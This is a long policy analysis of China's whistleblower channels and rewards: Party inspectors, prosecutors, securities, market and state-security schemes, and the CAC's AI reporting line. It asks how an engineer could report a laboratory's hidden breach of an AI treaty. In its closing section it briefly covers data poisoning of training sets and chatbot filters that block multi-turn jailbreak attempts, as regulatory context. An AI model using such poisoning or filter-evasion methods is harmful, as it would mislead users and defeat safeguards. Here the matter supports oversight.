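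A case may also be minor. Inspectors sort their responses into four grades. In those nine months of 2026, about half of the 1.385 million responses were in the mildest grade, criticism and education, and about 4% were in the most severe, for serious violations that may be crimes. These statistics don't cover what happened to the people who made the reports.

In 2025, the inspectors opened 1.012 million cases and punished 983,000 people, up from 889,000 people punished in 2024, according to Newsgd's *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*. They investigated 115 officials of provincial or ministerial rank or above, 42 more than the previous year. The system can clearly act against powerful people, but the published totals don't show how often a report from below prompts it to do so.

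### Party members who take accusations elsewhere

Many researchers in Chinese universities and state laboratories are Party members, which gives them an additional right to criticise and accuse other members, and additional duties about how they do it. When the Party revised its regulations on members' rights in 2020, the accompanying notice stated that members must perform their duties and observe discipline to exercise their rights.

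Under the regulations, a member should bring an accusation through Party channels and must not spread it around, post it online, or exaggerate the facts. This restriction is separate from the rules on state secrets, so a member who posted a true, unclassified account of a laboratory's misconduct could still have broken Party discipline.

The Party's general disciplinary regulations, last revised in December 2023, set penalties ranging from a warning to expulsion. Offences include spreading political rumours, publicly attacking the central leadership's policies and leaking confidential details of a disciplinary investigation. Officials can also be punished for suppressing accusations or retaliating against accusers, so a member can invoke the regulations for protection.

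Expulsion from the Party would damage a career in a state institution. Public employees who are not members are still bound by their own disciplinary codes. One Beijing university's Party propaganda office put all three sets of rules into a single study pack for staff and students (党委宣传部, *关于发布《师生理论学习指南》“党纪学习教育”学习专刊（第 1 期）的通知*, 2024). An engineer in a university laboratory may well have attended a session on them.

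The 2020 rules on accusations also require everyone who reports to the inspectors, whether or not they belong to the Party, to keep the result they receive confidential. The engineer would have to keep quiet about the result whether the inspectors had confirmed the breach or closed the case without looking at the training logs.

### What is left of the prosecutors' channel

Until 2018, the procuratorate was an obvious alternative for reporting corruption because it both investigated and prosecuted crimes by officials. Its 12309 line began in 2009 as a national number for tips and has since become a general public service that also takes appeals and complaints about legal bodies.

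Xie (2009), in *Exposing graft could get you rich*, reported that prosecutors could pay a person who exposed corruption 10% of the property recovered. The reward was generally under 100,000 yuan but could reach 200,000 for an important tip, and the Supreme People's Procuratorate could approve more in a major case.

In 2016 the procuratorate, the police ministry and the finance ministry issued much fuller rules on protecting and rewarding people who report official crimes. Only designated staff could hear a report, and they had to store the information on password-protected computers, according to Xinhua's *China regulates to protect whistleblowers on official crimes* (2016). The rules made prosecutors responsible for protecting whistleblowers, with help from the police.

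The rules also defined retaliation broadly. They covered violence and threats to property, sacking or demoting whistleblowers or their family members, and less obvious acts such as refusing to approve a whistleblower's application without a proper reason. Bian Jianlin, a law professor in Beijing, told Xinhua that such obscure forms of retaliation had been in "the dead zone of the legal system".

According to a law firm's summary in Conventus Law (2016), prosecutors could protect the safety and property of reporters and their close relatives, propose that other authorities correct the retaliation, and help arrange assistance or subsidies. Under the Criminal Law, a state official who retaliates can go to prison for up to seven years, but the offence would not cover the director of a private laboratory. The summary also mentions a labour regulation that penalises employers for retaliating against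 whistleblowers. This might close part of the gap left by the petition regulations, but it concerns labour inspections, and a company could argue that a report about AI training is unrelated to inspections.

The 2016 rules normally capped rewards at 200,000 yuan per case. A significant contribution could earn up to 500,000 yuan (then about $79,000), and the Supreme People's Procuratorate could approve a larger sum for an exceptional one. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) still give these limits in their guide to Chinese law in *Anti-Corruption 2026* and note that only people who report under their own names qualify. Other agencies now offer cash for tips under separate schemes.

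Most reports of official crime no longer go to prosecutors, the office these rules were written for. The Supervision Law, which took effect in March 2018, moved criminal investigations of public officials from prosecutors to new supervisory commissions. Prosecutors now receive most corruption cases after the commissions have finished investigating them. In the first 11 months of 2025, they accepted more than 27,000 cases from the commissions and prosecuted over 26,000 people, according to China Daily's *China maintains high-pressure anti-graft drive, sees rising prosecutions in 2025* (2026).

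Prosecutors kept the power to investigate some crimes by judicial officials, including abuse of power and forced confessions, and opened investigations of more than 1,300 such officials in the same period. The 2016 protections still fit this work fairly well. An engineer who reports a science official is less clearly protected. Under the 2020 rules, the supervisory commission that receives the report has a general duty to protect the reporter, but the rules don't list subtle workplace reprisals as the 2016 protections do. The commission may pay a reward if a real-name report plays an important part in a major case or leads to the recovery of large losses, but the rules don't specify amounts.

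The transfer did not prevent the authorities from applying the same standards to both bodies, and a commission might follow the 2016 definition of retaliation in practice. But an engineer who signed a report would be relying on the commission to adopt protections that its own rules do not spell out.

The procuratorate could still be useful if the laboratory's conduct was an ordinary crime. Police investigate most crimes that do not involve public officials, and prosecutors can require them to explain why they have not opened a case and order them to open one. People can ask for this through the 12309 line. This would be a sensible route for an engineer in a private company only if China had made the treaty violation a crime under its own law, because otherwise prosecutors would have no crime to order the police to investigate.

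### The 70% retaliation figure

Articles about whistleblowing in China often state that about 70% of whistleblowers suffer retaliation. The figure began circulating in 2010, when the Chinese newspaper Legal Daily attributed it to material from the Supreme People's Procuratorate. It was the share of people reporting suspected crimes to procuratorates who had experienced some degree of retaliation, open or disguised.

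The number covers only people who reported to prosecutors, not everyone who reports wrongdoing in China. It also combines very different harms. A beating would count, and apparently so would a transfer to a worse job that the employer could defend as lawful. The usual citation gives no sample size, period or method, so it is unclear whether prosecutors surveyed the people who reported, reviewed their files or made an estimate.

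Figures on retaliation probably contain errors in both directions. People who suffered retaliation had a reason to contact the prosecutors again, which would make them easier to count. Other victims would have kept quiet for fear of worse, or never learned why they weren't promoted. People who reported anonymously may have been safer, but prosecutors could hardly have followed up with them.

The figure also predates the 2016 rules, the transfer of investigations and the inspectors' current procedures, so it does not show that an engineer who reports in 2026 has a 70% chance of retaliation. Still, it came from the institution that was asking people to report, which had no obvious motive to exaggerate the danger. It is decent evidence that retaliation was common enough for prosecutors to consider it a real problem. The broad definition of retaliation they adopted six years later suggests that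 they had seen many disguised cases.

### Two real-name reports

In December 2012 Luo Changping, deputy editor of the business magazine Caijing, publicly accused Liu Tienan of fraud over academic credentials, improper business dealings and threats against a former lover. Liu headed the National Energy Administration and was a deputy head of China's main economic planning agency. Luo posted the accusations on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, under his own name and addressed them to the CCDI. The energy administration's press office quickly dismissed them as slander.

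The inspectors announced in May 2013 that they were investigating Liu. In December 2014, a court sentenced him to life in prison for taking about 36 million yuan in bribes. By the ordinary standard, the report worked. Liu was a minister-level official and his agency had denied everything, but the case reached people senior enough to overrule the agency.

Luo's case is a limited precedent for an engineer. Luo was an experienced investigative journalist with a large audience, and his accusations were public from the start, so officials could not quietly discard them. An engineer who made accusations publicly would break Party rules if they were a member, and could go to prison if they held classified training records. The timing also helped Luo, because Xi Jinping had just become Party leader and begun an anti-corruption campaign. Caijing moved Luo out of the newsroom in November 2013, though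 it is unclear whether the Liu case was the reason.

Li Guofu, who ran a property company in Fuyang, Anhui province, travelled to Beijing to accuse Zhang Zhi'an, the Party secretary of the city's Yingquan district, of using land illegally, among other things. Zhang had become notorious for a lavish government office that local people called the "White House".

In August 2007 Zhang obtained an accusation letter and concluded that Li was behind it. Zhang then turned to Wang Cheng, the head of the district procuratorate, and had prosecutors pursue Li, whom they detained that month. Li died in a prison hospital in March 2008, before any trial. The authorities called the death a suicide, which Li's family disputed.

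In February 2010, a court in Anhui convicted Zhang of bribery and of retaliating against Li. It imposed a death sentence with a two-year reprieve, which in China usually becomes life in prison. It sentenced Wang to six years for the retaliation. The convictions came almost two years after Li's death and after heavy coverage in Chinese newspapers.

The case also shows why the rank of the accused matters. Zhang was only a district official, but as Party secretary had enough influence over the district procuratorate to turn it against Li, whose accusation it should have received. The 2018 transfer would make it harder for a district prosecutor to open a corruption case against a whistleblower today, but the equivalent power now belongs to the local supervisory commission, which also answers partly to the local Party committee.

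One success and one disaster don't show how most reports end. Both cases became famous because they were extreme, and both predate the current rules. Reports probably more often lead to an investigation that the public never hears about, or to no investigation.

### Independence from the accused

Defenders of the system can point to changes since Li's death. Local inspectors answer to both the Party committee at their own level and the commission above them. Provisional rules from 2017 gave the higher commission the main say over investigations, and the permanent rules that replaced them kept this principle. Local inspectors must report leads and new cases to the higher commission as well as to the local committee, which makes it harder for a local Party secretary to quietly stop a case.

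The CCDI has also tried to weaken inspectors' local ties. Li Xi's report describes moving deputy heads of city and county commissions to posts away from their home areas, because inspectors struggle to supervise people they know. The CCDI has finished placing its own teams in all centrally managed companies. Provincial commissions are testing a similar arrangement in provincial universities and state-owned companies, which would help an engineer there avoid reporting to a discipline office that depends on the employer.

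Li Xi nevertheless acknowledged in the report that supervision is still distant from above, soft among equals and difficult from below. An accusation from an engineer is supervision from below. Under the dual arrangement, the local Party committee also still hears about important cases, even when it cannot stop them.

The discipline inspectors are openly subordinate to the Party's central leadership. Under the 2021 regulations on discipline commissions, their highest political principle is to uphold Xi Jinping's position as the core of the Party and the authority of the central leadership. The supervisory commissions also work under the Party's overall leadership. Critics see the whole anti-corruption campaign as a means of control. CECC quotes the Rights Defense Network, a monitoring group, as saying that two official notices from early 2026 "strengthen top-down control of power".

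This subordination could help with a hidden violation. One of the inspectors' main tasks is to check whether lower officials carry out the central leadership's decisions. In his report, Li Xi told them to go after officials who ignore orders, or who comply in public and do something else in private. *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection*, in the newsletter trackingpeoplesdaily, translates the official phrase for such officials as "two-faced people". If the leadership had made compliance with an AI treaty a firm national policy, city officials who hid a training run would fit that description well. The engineer's report could even qualify for the formal instruction and three-month deadline.

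The argument depends on the treaty having that status. The same report told inspectors to support the development of advanced industries and to encourage officials who take initiative. A city leader could present the training run as bold support for a national priority, and inspectors would use the leadership's most recent signals to decide which instruction mattered more.

The inspectors' loyalty to the Party leadership makes them no help when the leadership itself ordered the violation. On paper, the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) accepts accusations against any member of the Central Committee, including members of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership. In practice, inspectors remove officials of that rank when the leadership wants them removed. They would have no basis for treating the leadership's own decision as misconduct, and they could treat an engineer who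 objected to it as politically disloyal. Their secrecy rules would then keep the violation hidden from the other parties to the treaty, because nobody in the process would have permission to tell them.

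## Cash rewards for reporting violations in China

Prosecutors and inspectors pay for reports about officials. Other Chinese agencies pay for reports about companies, and since 2024 several have written rules specifically for employees. These schemes might suit an engineer at a private laboratory, whose director may be neither a Party member nor an official and so largely outside the inspectors' authority. China has no unified whistleblower law, as the law firm CMS's *Managing Whistleblower Allegations in China* (2026) points out, so each agency sets rules for its own field, such as share fraud or unsafe food. The public line for reporting AI violations is separate from all these schemes.

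### The 2026 securities rules

In January 2026 the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which polices the stock and futures markets, and the finance ministry published new rules on rewards. China Securities Journal (2026), a state financial newspaper, described the main changes:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as a share of the penalty | 1% | 3% |
| Smallest penalty that qualifies | 100,000 yuan | 1 million yuan |
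| Usual ceiling for a major lead | 100,000 yuan | 500,000 yuan |
| Top ceiling | 300,000 or 600,000 yuan | 1 million yuan |

The penalty here means fines plus confiscated gains. The highest reward ceiling applies if the case has a major nationwide impact, the sums are exceptionally large, or the person reporting is an insider, so an employee can qualify for it just by proving their employment.

If a company pays a penalty of 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million), an insider whose tip led to the case would get 3%, or 300,000 yuan. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). This case would qualify, and the American award would be 1 million to 3 million yuan. It would probably be near the top of that range, because the SEC presumes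 the full 30% when the award would stay below $5 million and nothing counts against the whistleblower.

The gap widens in big cases because the American scheme has no comparable ceiling. A Chinese insider's reward stops growing at 1 million yuan, which corresponds to a penalty of about 33 million yuan. Most cases are probably smaller than that. China Securities Journal reported in April that the CSRC issued 661 penalty decisions in 2025, totaling 15.474 billion yuan. The average was about 23 million yuan per decision, and a few huge fines presumably pulled it up.

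The higher threshold excludes some cases that the old rules covered. The CSRC first paid rewards under its 2014 rules in 2019, for tips in three cases, according to Caixin's *China Securities Regulator Rewards Whistleblowers in Three Cases* (2019). One involved Jiangsu Yabaite, a construction company that invented a project in Pakistan and inflated its revenue by 583 million yuan. The company was fined 600,000 yuan, so a 1% reward would have been 6,000 yuan. The same fine would now fall below the threshold, although the new rules also cover major cases that seriously damage the market or investors.

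### Who can claim, and how

The previous rules, from 2020, excluded anonymous reporters from rewards, according to *China's Whistleblowing Advances in Financial and Pharma Sectors*, an article by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun. The new rules let them claim a reward if they later supply their real names and proof that they sent the tip. An engineer could therefore stay anonymous during the investigation and decide afterwards whether to reveal their identity for the reward.

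People who played a secondary or supporting part in the violation can also be eligible for a reward. This matters for a laboratory because the engineer with the best evidence of a hidden training run may well have helped to run it. Even if rewarded, the engineer might still be punished for helping. People who withdraw their tips or obstruct the investigation get nothing.

The CSRC pays rewards in batches that depend on its annual budget, and only after it has collected enough of the penalty to cover the reward. It publishes a list of cases, and anyone who supplied a lead has three months to register a claim or lose it. 财新网's *证监会拟奖励17宗案件“吹哨人” 奖金最高100万元* (2026) stresses that the CSRC does not contact reporters first. Someone who sent a tip years ago and stopped following the case could easily miss the deadline.

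The first list under the new rules appeared on 18 September 2026 and covered 17 cases, with claims open until 18 December. *证监会拟对17起案件线索的“吹哨人”给予奖励* (范, 2026) reproduces the list. Nine of the cases concern false or missing disclosures by companies, and others involve private funds and unlicensed securities businesses. One case, probably the closest match to a laboratory that falsifies its training records, is against an accounting firm that failed in its audit duties and forged, altered or destroyed its working papers.

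Some of the penalties date from 2021, so the people who reported those cases have waited around five years. The list does not give the size of the rewards or show which tips came from insiders. Seventeen cases over five years is few compared with 661 penalty decisions in 2025 alone. By comparison, the SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in its 2025 financial year.

The SEC received about 27,000 tips that year, although two people sent about 12,000 of them. China was among the five foreign countries from which the most tips came. The SEC doesn't break these tips down by nationality or subject, but they are some evidence that people in China report to a foreign government, at least about securities. An engineer there who sent classified training records to a foreign government would be subject to the criminal laws on disclosure abroad.

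### What protection the securities rules promise

CSRC staff must anonymize the reporter's identity and record any use they make of it, such as to check a fact or pay a reward. The rules forbid retaliation through violence, threats, defamation or leaks of private information. Employers also may not end or change insiders' contracts to stop them from reporting. If a listed company or a securities firm retaliates, the regulator must treat this as a defect in the company's governance and respond according to its severity. Penalties are heavier if the company's compliance or audit staff took part.

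This goes further than the petition regulations, which leave it unclear whether a private employer would face any penalty. It also gives enforcement to a regulator that the company has to keep dealing with. But the newspaper's account of the rules mentions neither compensation nor a right to return to the job. General labour law adds little protection. According to CMS, a company that retaliates against a whistleblower is first ordered to correct this, and if it ignores the order it can be fined 2,000 to 20,000 yuan. That fine would be negligible for a large AI company.

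Seeking a reward can also expose the whistleblower. 刘 and 刘 (2026), in *中国证监会拟对17起案件线索的“吹哨人”给予奖励*, report that the regulator promises strict confidentiality. But the public list names the companies, so each of them knows that somebody supplied a lead. An insider who wants the higher reward ceiling must also submit proof of employment. If only a few people at a company saw the false accounts, the list alone might be enough to restart a search for the source.

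The scheme is fairly independent of local government. Most of the penalties on the list came from the CSRC's provincial branches, which answer to the national regulator, not the provincial government. A mayor who wants to protect a local company has less influence over them than over a city petition office.

An AI engineer could use the scheme only if the laboratory's conduct was also a securities violation. A listed company that hid a treaty breach from its shareholders might have made a false disclosure if the breach was important enough to affect the share price. Many AI laboratories are not listed, and state research institutes have no shareholders.

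### Food, drugs and other products

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) covers a much wider range of businesses. Under rules in force since December 2021, it pays up to 1 million yuan for reports of major violations involving food, drugs, industrial products and special equipment such as lifts and boilers. A violation is major if it is a suspected crime or leads to a severe penalty, such as a closure, the loss of a licence or a large fine. The report must identify the offender, supply key evidence and contain facts the regulator did not already know. Zhong Lun notes that many consider these conditions hard to meet.

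SAMR has since tried to encourage employees in particular to report. In September 2024 it issued a notice on rewards for people inside food companies, as 环球网 reported, and in May 2025 it issued a similar notice for drugs and medical devices with the drug regulator and the finance ministry. The 2025 notice covers only real-name reports, but it defines insiders broadly, including current staff, people who left within the past year, temporary workers and some suppliers.

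In July 2025 SAMR announced that a national online system for food-safety insiders was running. An official there listed four kinds of problem that people can report, in an account by Xinhua:

- misconduct by staff, such as changing production dates;
- dangerous materials, such as expired ingredients or illegal additives;
- unsafe premises or storage;
- management failures, such as forged test reports.

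The system accepts real-name and anonymous reports and lets people track their cases. Liu Jun, a deputy head of SAMR, argued that employees are the first to notice problems with ingredients, equipment and procedures, and that offenders have become better at hiding violations from inspectors. A similar argument would apply to AI, because an inspector at a data centre cannot easily tell what a training run was for.

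Insiders can use the system to report to the regulator or to their company, which can open a free account to receive staff reports. This is part of a wider plan that a national food-safety commission issued in June 2025 for food businesses to set up internal channels and pay their own rewards. Larger businesses and those in priority areas had until the end of 2025 to do this, and the rest, including importers and exporters, have until the end of 2026.

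An internal channel makes sense when management wants to know about a fault, such as a broken refrigerator, but is a poor choice when management ordered the violation, because the report goes straight to the people responsible.

### How much insiders get in Shanghai and Beijing

Local governments set the details of the market rewards, which vary considerably. Under Shanghai's 2025 market rules, informants receive 1%, 3% or 5% of the penalty, depending on the quality of the evidence and the gravity of the offence, and insiders receive double. On a 10 million yuan penalty, an insider with the best evidence would get 1 million yuan, which is the national ceiling and more than three times what the securities scheme would pay.

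Shanghai's separate food rules also double the top grade of reward for insiders, but normally cap rewards at 500,000 yuan. They distinguish anonymous reports from those they call pseudonymous, in which the person gives a code, such as part of an identity number, that lets officials contact them. Someone who leaves no means of contact cannot claim a reward. An insider who claims one must show identification and evidence of employment, according to the Shanghai Municipal Bureau of Justice's English text of the *Measures of Shanghai Municipality for Rewarding the Reports on Food Safety Violations* (2026).

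Beijing's market regulator published draft rules in July 2026. Li (2026) reported in *China targets platform-economy risks in Beijing whistleblower revamp* that much of the attention is on food delivery and online shopping. The draft uses the same three percentages and the same ceiling as Shanghai's market rules, but it raises an insider's reward by only a tenth, so the insider in the example would get 550,000 yuan.

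The draft encourages insiders to report under their real names but also accepts anonymous reports. Only insiders who ask for a reward must show identity documents and proof of their link to the company. The regulator can agree on an identification code with an insider, who can then use it to help with the investigation and collect the money. This should reduce the number of officials who see the insider's name. People who committed the violation cannot normally claim a reward, but the draft makes an exception for insiders.

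All these percentages apply only when there is a fine. Without one, the best grade of report earns at least 5,000 yuan in both cities, which is a small return for risking a career. A state laboratory that broke an AI treaty might well have its director replaced instead of being fined. Even 1 million yuan may be less than a senior AI engineer could earn in a year or two, so rewards on this scale seem more likely to persuade people who already wanted to report than people who did not.

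### The Changsheng vaccine case

The best-known Chinese case that began with such a tip predates most of these rules. In July 2018 the national drug regulator announced that Changchun Changsheng, a vaccine maker in Jilin province, had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine. The regulator had inspected the factory after receiving a tip, which Chinese media reported came from an employee. In October the authorities imposed penalties of about 9.1 billion yuan. The national leadership also punished officials, including a deputy governor of Jilin.

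This was close to the kind of hidden violation that matters for a treaty. The company had faked its records well enough to pass routine checks, and national authorities acted against the company and the local officials who had failed to supervise it. If the employee was the source, one report was enough to prompt their action.

However, public anger probably also drove much of the response. Parents had just learned that the same company had sold substandard vaccines for children, and the leadership had to respond. An illegal training run has no obvious victims, and the public might never hear of it. The case also shows that the reward ceilings have little to do with the value of a tip, since 1 million yuan would be about 0.01% of the penalty.

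### Rewards from the Ministry of State Security

China also pays people to report threats to national security, and the engineer could be the person reported. In April 2017, Beijing's state security bureau began offering up to 500,000 yuan for useful information about spies, according to Global Voices' *China's Latest Step to Root Out Foreign Spies?* (2017). ARC WATCHING's *中国､報奨額200万円の密告奨励制度を新設* (2022) reports that the city received nearly 5,000 tips in a year, though that figure does not show how many were true.

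In June 2022 the Ministry of State Security introduced a national scheme. The full text appears in Japanese in CISTEC's *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その 2）* (2023), a briefing by a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls. The rules have four levels of cash reward:

| Contribution to preventing, stopping or punishing the threat | Reward |
|---|---|
| Some | Up to 10,000 yuan |
| Important | 10,000 to 30,000 yuan |
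| Major, in a serious case | 30,000 to 100,000 yuan |
| Exceptionally major, in a serious case | 100,000 yuan or more |

The top reward level has no stated maximum. The ministry can give a certificate instead of money. To qualify, a report must identify a target or give specific leads, and it must contain information new to the ministry or add useful detail to what it already knows. The ministry must also confirm the report. The reward does not require a fine, so it does not depend on anyone's ability to pay.

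The scheme accepts anonymous reports, but as in the securities scheme, the person must be identifiable to collect a reward. Officials must keep the person's identity secret, and state security officers who leak it face discipline or prosecution. If reporting puts the person or a close relative in physical danger, they can ask for protection, and the ministry must act without being asked if it thinks protection is necessary. An employer that retaliates against an employee for reporting, or holds back the employee's report, faces unspecified legal consequences.

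As written, this protection is at least as good as what the company schemes offer, and the ministry is better placed to provide it because a laboratory director has good reason to fear state security more than a labour inspector.

### How a colleague could be paid for reporting the engineer

Suppose the engineer decides that the domestic channels are hopeless and sends the training logs to the treaty's international body, and a colleague notices. Under the revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023, espionage includes illegally supplying state secrets or intelligence in collusion with a foreign organisation, even one with no link to a spy agency. The law also covers supplying other documents and data that concern "national security and interests". This category is broader than the wording of Article 111 of the Criminal Law and could easily include the records of an advanced AI system.

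The colleague could call the ministry's hotline, 12339, and give a name, a date and a description of the files. If investigators confirmed the report and stopped or punished the disclosure, the colleague would have a good claim to a reward, whether or not the logs proved a treaty violation. The colleague would also be obeying the law, because the same statute requires anyone who discovers espionage to report it promptly.

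The effect on the engineer would begin well before any disclosure, because every colleague asked to confirm the evidence would have a duty, and a financial reason, to report the conversation. The cash is small compared with an AI salary, so the duty and the fear of seeming complicit probably matter more.

Under rules from 2021, every organisation must also report suspicious circumstances to state security and teach its staff to guard against espionage. Those on a list of high-risk organisations must brief staff before foreign trips and interview them on their return. A leading AI laboratory would be an obvious candidate for the list, so an engineer who met treaty officials at a conference abroad might have to account for the trip afterwards.

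Public enthusiasm can extend the scheme beyond its written rules. Chinese nationalists call liberal commentators "walking 500k", meaning that reporting one is worth a 500,000 yuan reward, according to CNN's *China offers $15,000 cash — or a ‘spiritual reward’ — for national security tip-offs* (2022). The phrase is partly a joke, and the rules punish people who invent accusations, but it suggests that many people think the rewards apply to critics in general and not only to spies.

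### Whose conduct, and whose interest

The securities and market schemes pay people to report businesses and those who work in or with them, and mainly protect investors and consumers from losing money or falling ill. The state security scheme protects the state from whatever the ministry considers a threat, and pays people to report anyone, including foreigners, employers and neighbours.

The two overlap in that the government benefits from both. Tips about companies save the cost of inspections, bring in fines, and help the central government find out what local officials have let pass. The growth of the company schemes is therefore decent evidence that the leadership wants insiders to report when their information serves its policies. It is much weaker evidence that the leadership supports whistleblowers in general, since none of the schemes invites employees to report decisions by the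 national leadership.

China could copy the company model fairly easily for hidden violations. It would need to make a breach of the treaty an offence under Chinese law, attach a large fine, and send the reports to a national regulator with no stake in the laboratory's success. A minimum reward that did not depend on the fine would help in state laboratories. A higher maximum reward would also help, given what AI engineers earn.

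The state security hotline might help the engineer in such a case. The 2022 rules do not limit reports to spying for foreigners, and they clearly allow for employees reporting misconduct at work. If the leadership had declared uncontrolled AI a threat to national security, a secret training run could be reportable, and the report would go to an agency that local officials would find hard to obstruct. But the engineer would need to be sure that the leadership had not approved the run.

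## China's public reporting line for AI violations

In June 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, opened a section for AI complaints at its reporting centre, which already took reports of online pornography, gambling and rumours. Securities regulators and food inspectors will act on a tip about an AI laboratory only if it concerns shares or food.

The regulator's notice of 12 June appears in full in Xinhua's *中央网信办举报中心开设“涉AI应用乱象举报专区”* (2026). People can call 12377, use a website of the same name or an app, or contact the centre's accounts on Weibo and WeChat. The notice lists 14 kinds of problem, seven about AI services and seven about content:

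| AI services | Content |
|---|---|
| Large models without the required filing or registration | Distorted versions of classic works, and "digital swill" |
| Weak platform security and filtering | False information |
| Unsafe training data | Impersonation |
| Data poisoning | Violent, vulgar or otherwise harmful material |
| Missing labels on AI-generated content | Harm to minors |
| Misuse of AI for illegal activity | AI-run accounts that post as if they were real people |
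| Poor safety management of open-source models | AI products and apps that break the rules |

Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes "digital swill" as low-grade AI material with muddled logic, harmful values or distorted cultural narratives. The notice defines none of the categories, so the centre's staff have wide discretion over what fits.

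### The categories closest to frontier development

Anyone with a screenshot can report most of the content problems. An engineer's inside knowledge is more useful for reporting the service problems, because several of them concern how a company builds and controls a model.

The filing category looks the most promising at first. A company that wants to launch a generative AI service applies through the provincial cyberspace office, which passes the application to the CAC, according to the Guangzhou government's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The CAC then publishes a number for each service that passes. Services built on someone else's filed model are registered separately. In July 2026, the CAC announced that seven AI services for phones, including Apple Intelligence, had completed filing, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

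But the duty to file applies to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by another Chinese law firm, describes the same test in the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. China's interim measures on generative AI also exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model and use it internally for years without having to file.

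The platform security category mainly concerns filters. In its account of the first phase of a wider campaign, the CAC praised the AI company Zhipu for checking conversations in which a user's intent reverses over several turns. It also praised Xiyu, better known abroad as MiniMax, for blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). An engineer who knew that a public chatbot regularly failed to block such requests would have a good case for reporting it.

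The training-data category seems to cover what the data contain. The regulator's examples of good practice include chatbot makers that screen raw training text to keep illegal material out of the answers. No category covers how much computing power a company uses on the data.

"Data poisoning" has a narrower everyday meaning in China than in AI research, where it usually means tampering with training data to change how a model behaves. The newsletter datayuan, in *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓*, describes an industry that floods the web with false product claims so that chatbots will repeat them. Brands pay a specialist firm to mass-produce the text and post it through networks of accounts. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026) also describes services that manipulate the sources AI systems draw on. In these cases, advertisers are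 the culprits and the AI company is closer to a victim. The category probably also covers an employee who secretly planted harmful examples in a model's training data, since the CAC praised DeepSeek for screening its data for malicious samples.

The open-source category may matter more for a treaty than its place at the bottom of the list suggests. Leading Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was then the largest open-source model, according to Merits & Tree. Once people have downloaded the weights, a company cannot recall them or force users to keep its filters on. It is unclear what the CAC counts as poor safety management in this category. The only open-source material in its published results was nine datasets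 it had removed.

### Would a treaty breach fit the list?

If a treaty limited the size of training runs and required countries to declare their large chip clusters, a company that secretly assembled 50,000 advanced chips would break it before training anything. None of the 14 categories mentions chips, data centres or computing power, so an engineer who wanted to report only the cluster would have no category to file it under.

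A training run above the agreed limit would not fit either, as long as the model stayed inside the laboratory. If the company released the model without filing, the engineer could report the missing filing, and investigators might then discover the training run. But if the company filed properly, it would have complied with Chinese law, because the filing rules set no limit on computing power.

The notice has no category for lying to the authorities, so a falsified treaty declaration would be covered only if it happened to fit another category. The papers that companies submit for algorithm filing, a related procedure, include a signed commitment and a safety self-assessment, according to the Guangzhou guide. If the company had repeated the false information there, the engineer could report a defective filing. The treaty declaration itself would presumably go to a different office.

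The line would work best for reporting a concealed dangerous capability. If tests showed that a new chatbot could guide a beginner through a serious cyberattack, and managers hid the results and launched it anyway, an engineer should be able to report this as weak platform security. If the company had also published the model's weights, the open-source category should apply too. But if managers kept the model for internal use, the engineer would struggle to fit the case into any category, even though the capability might be just as dangerous.

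The category on illegal activity would be an awkward way to fill these gaps, even if China made treaty breaches illegal under its own law. It covers people who misuse AI to break the law, but an engineer reporting an oversized training run would be complaining about how someone built the AI.

The CAC could fairly easily add a category for undeclared computing power to the list, since this would take only another line in its next notice. It has run AI campaigns in two successive years, each with its own targets. The 2025 campaign lasted three months and covered illegal AI applications, the identification of AI-generated content, impersonation, rumours and pornography, according to China Daily (2025). Finding staff who could tell from logs whether a training run had broken the limit would be harder, since most of the centre's work concerns what people post online.

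### What the 2026 campaign achieved

The CAC opened the AI section to support a four-month campaign it had launched on 30 April. The first phase dealt mostly with problems in AI services, including missing filings, unsafe training data and weak labelling, according to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026). The second phase dealt with content. The CAC published results on 6 July and 2 September. The September results appear in Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

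| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Products acted against | Over 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products | Over 2,400 websites, apps and similar services |
| Items of information removed | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts acted against | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

The CAC also took more than 1,300 AI-related goods off sale in the first phase. A chatbot that had skipped filing and a small website with missing labels could each count as one of the 14,000 products. The first-phase results do not show how many of those products had a filing problem, and they do not identify any offenders.

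The official account of those results names five well-known companies, Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, as examples of good conduct and mentions no penalty against any of them. Huawei, for instance, had added checks on filing and labelling to its app store, and Alibaba had improved its detection of illegal material. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026), an entry in a policy tracker, describes the results as involving all five, which could suggest that the CAC had punished them.

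In the second phase, the CAC published examples of offenders but masked their names with asterisks. Most were social media accounts that had, among other things, faked disaster footage, put celebrities' faces into vulgar videos or made disturbing cartoons for children. A few were AI platforms whose chatbot characters contained pornographic material. The CAC said that platforms that refused to correct such problems would face measures such as warnings, fines, removal from app stores or closure. The regulator clearly has power over companies that serve the public, but there is no evidence from the campaign that it has ever used this power over a training run inside a laboratory.

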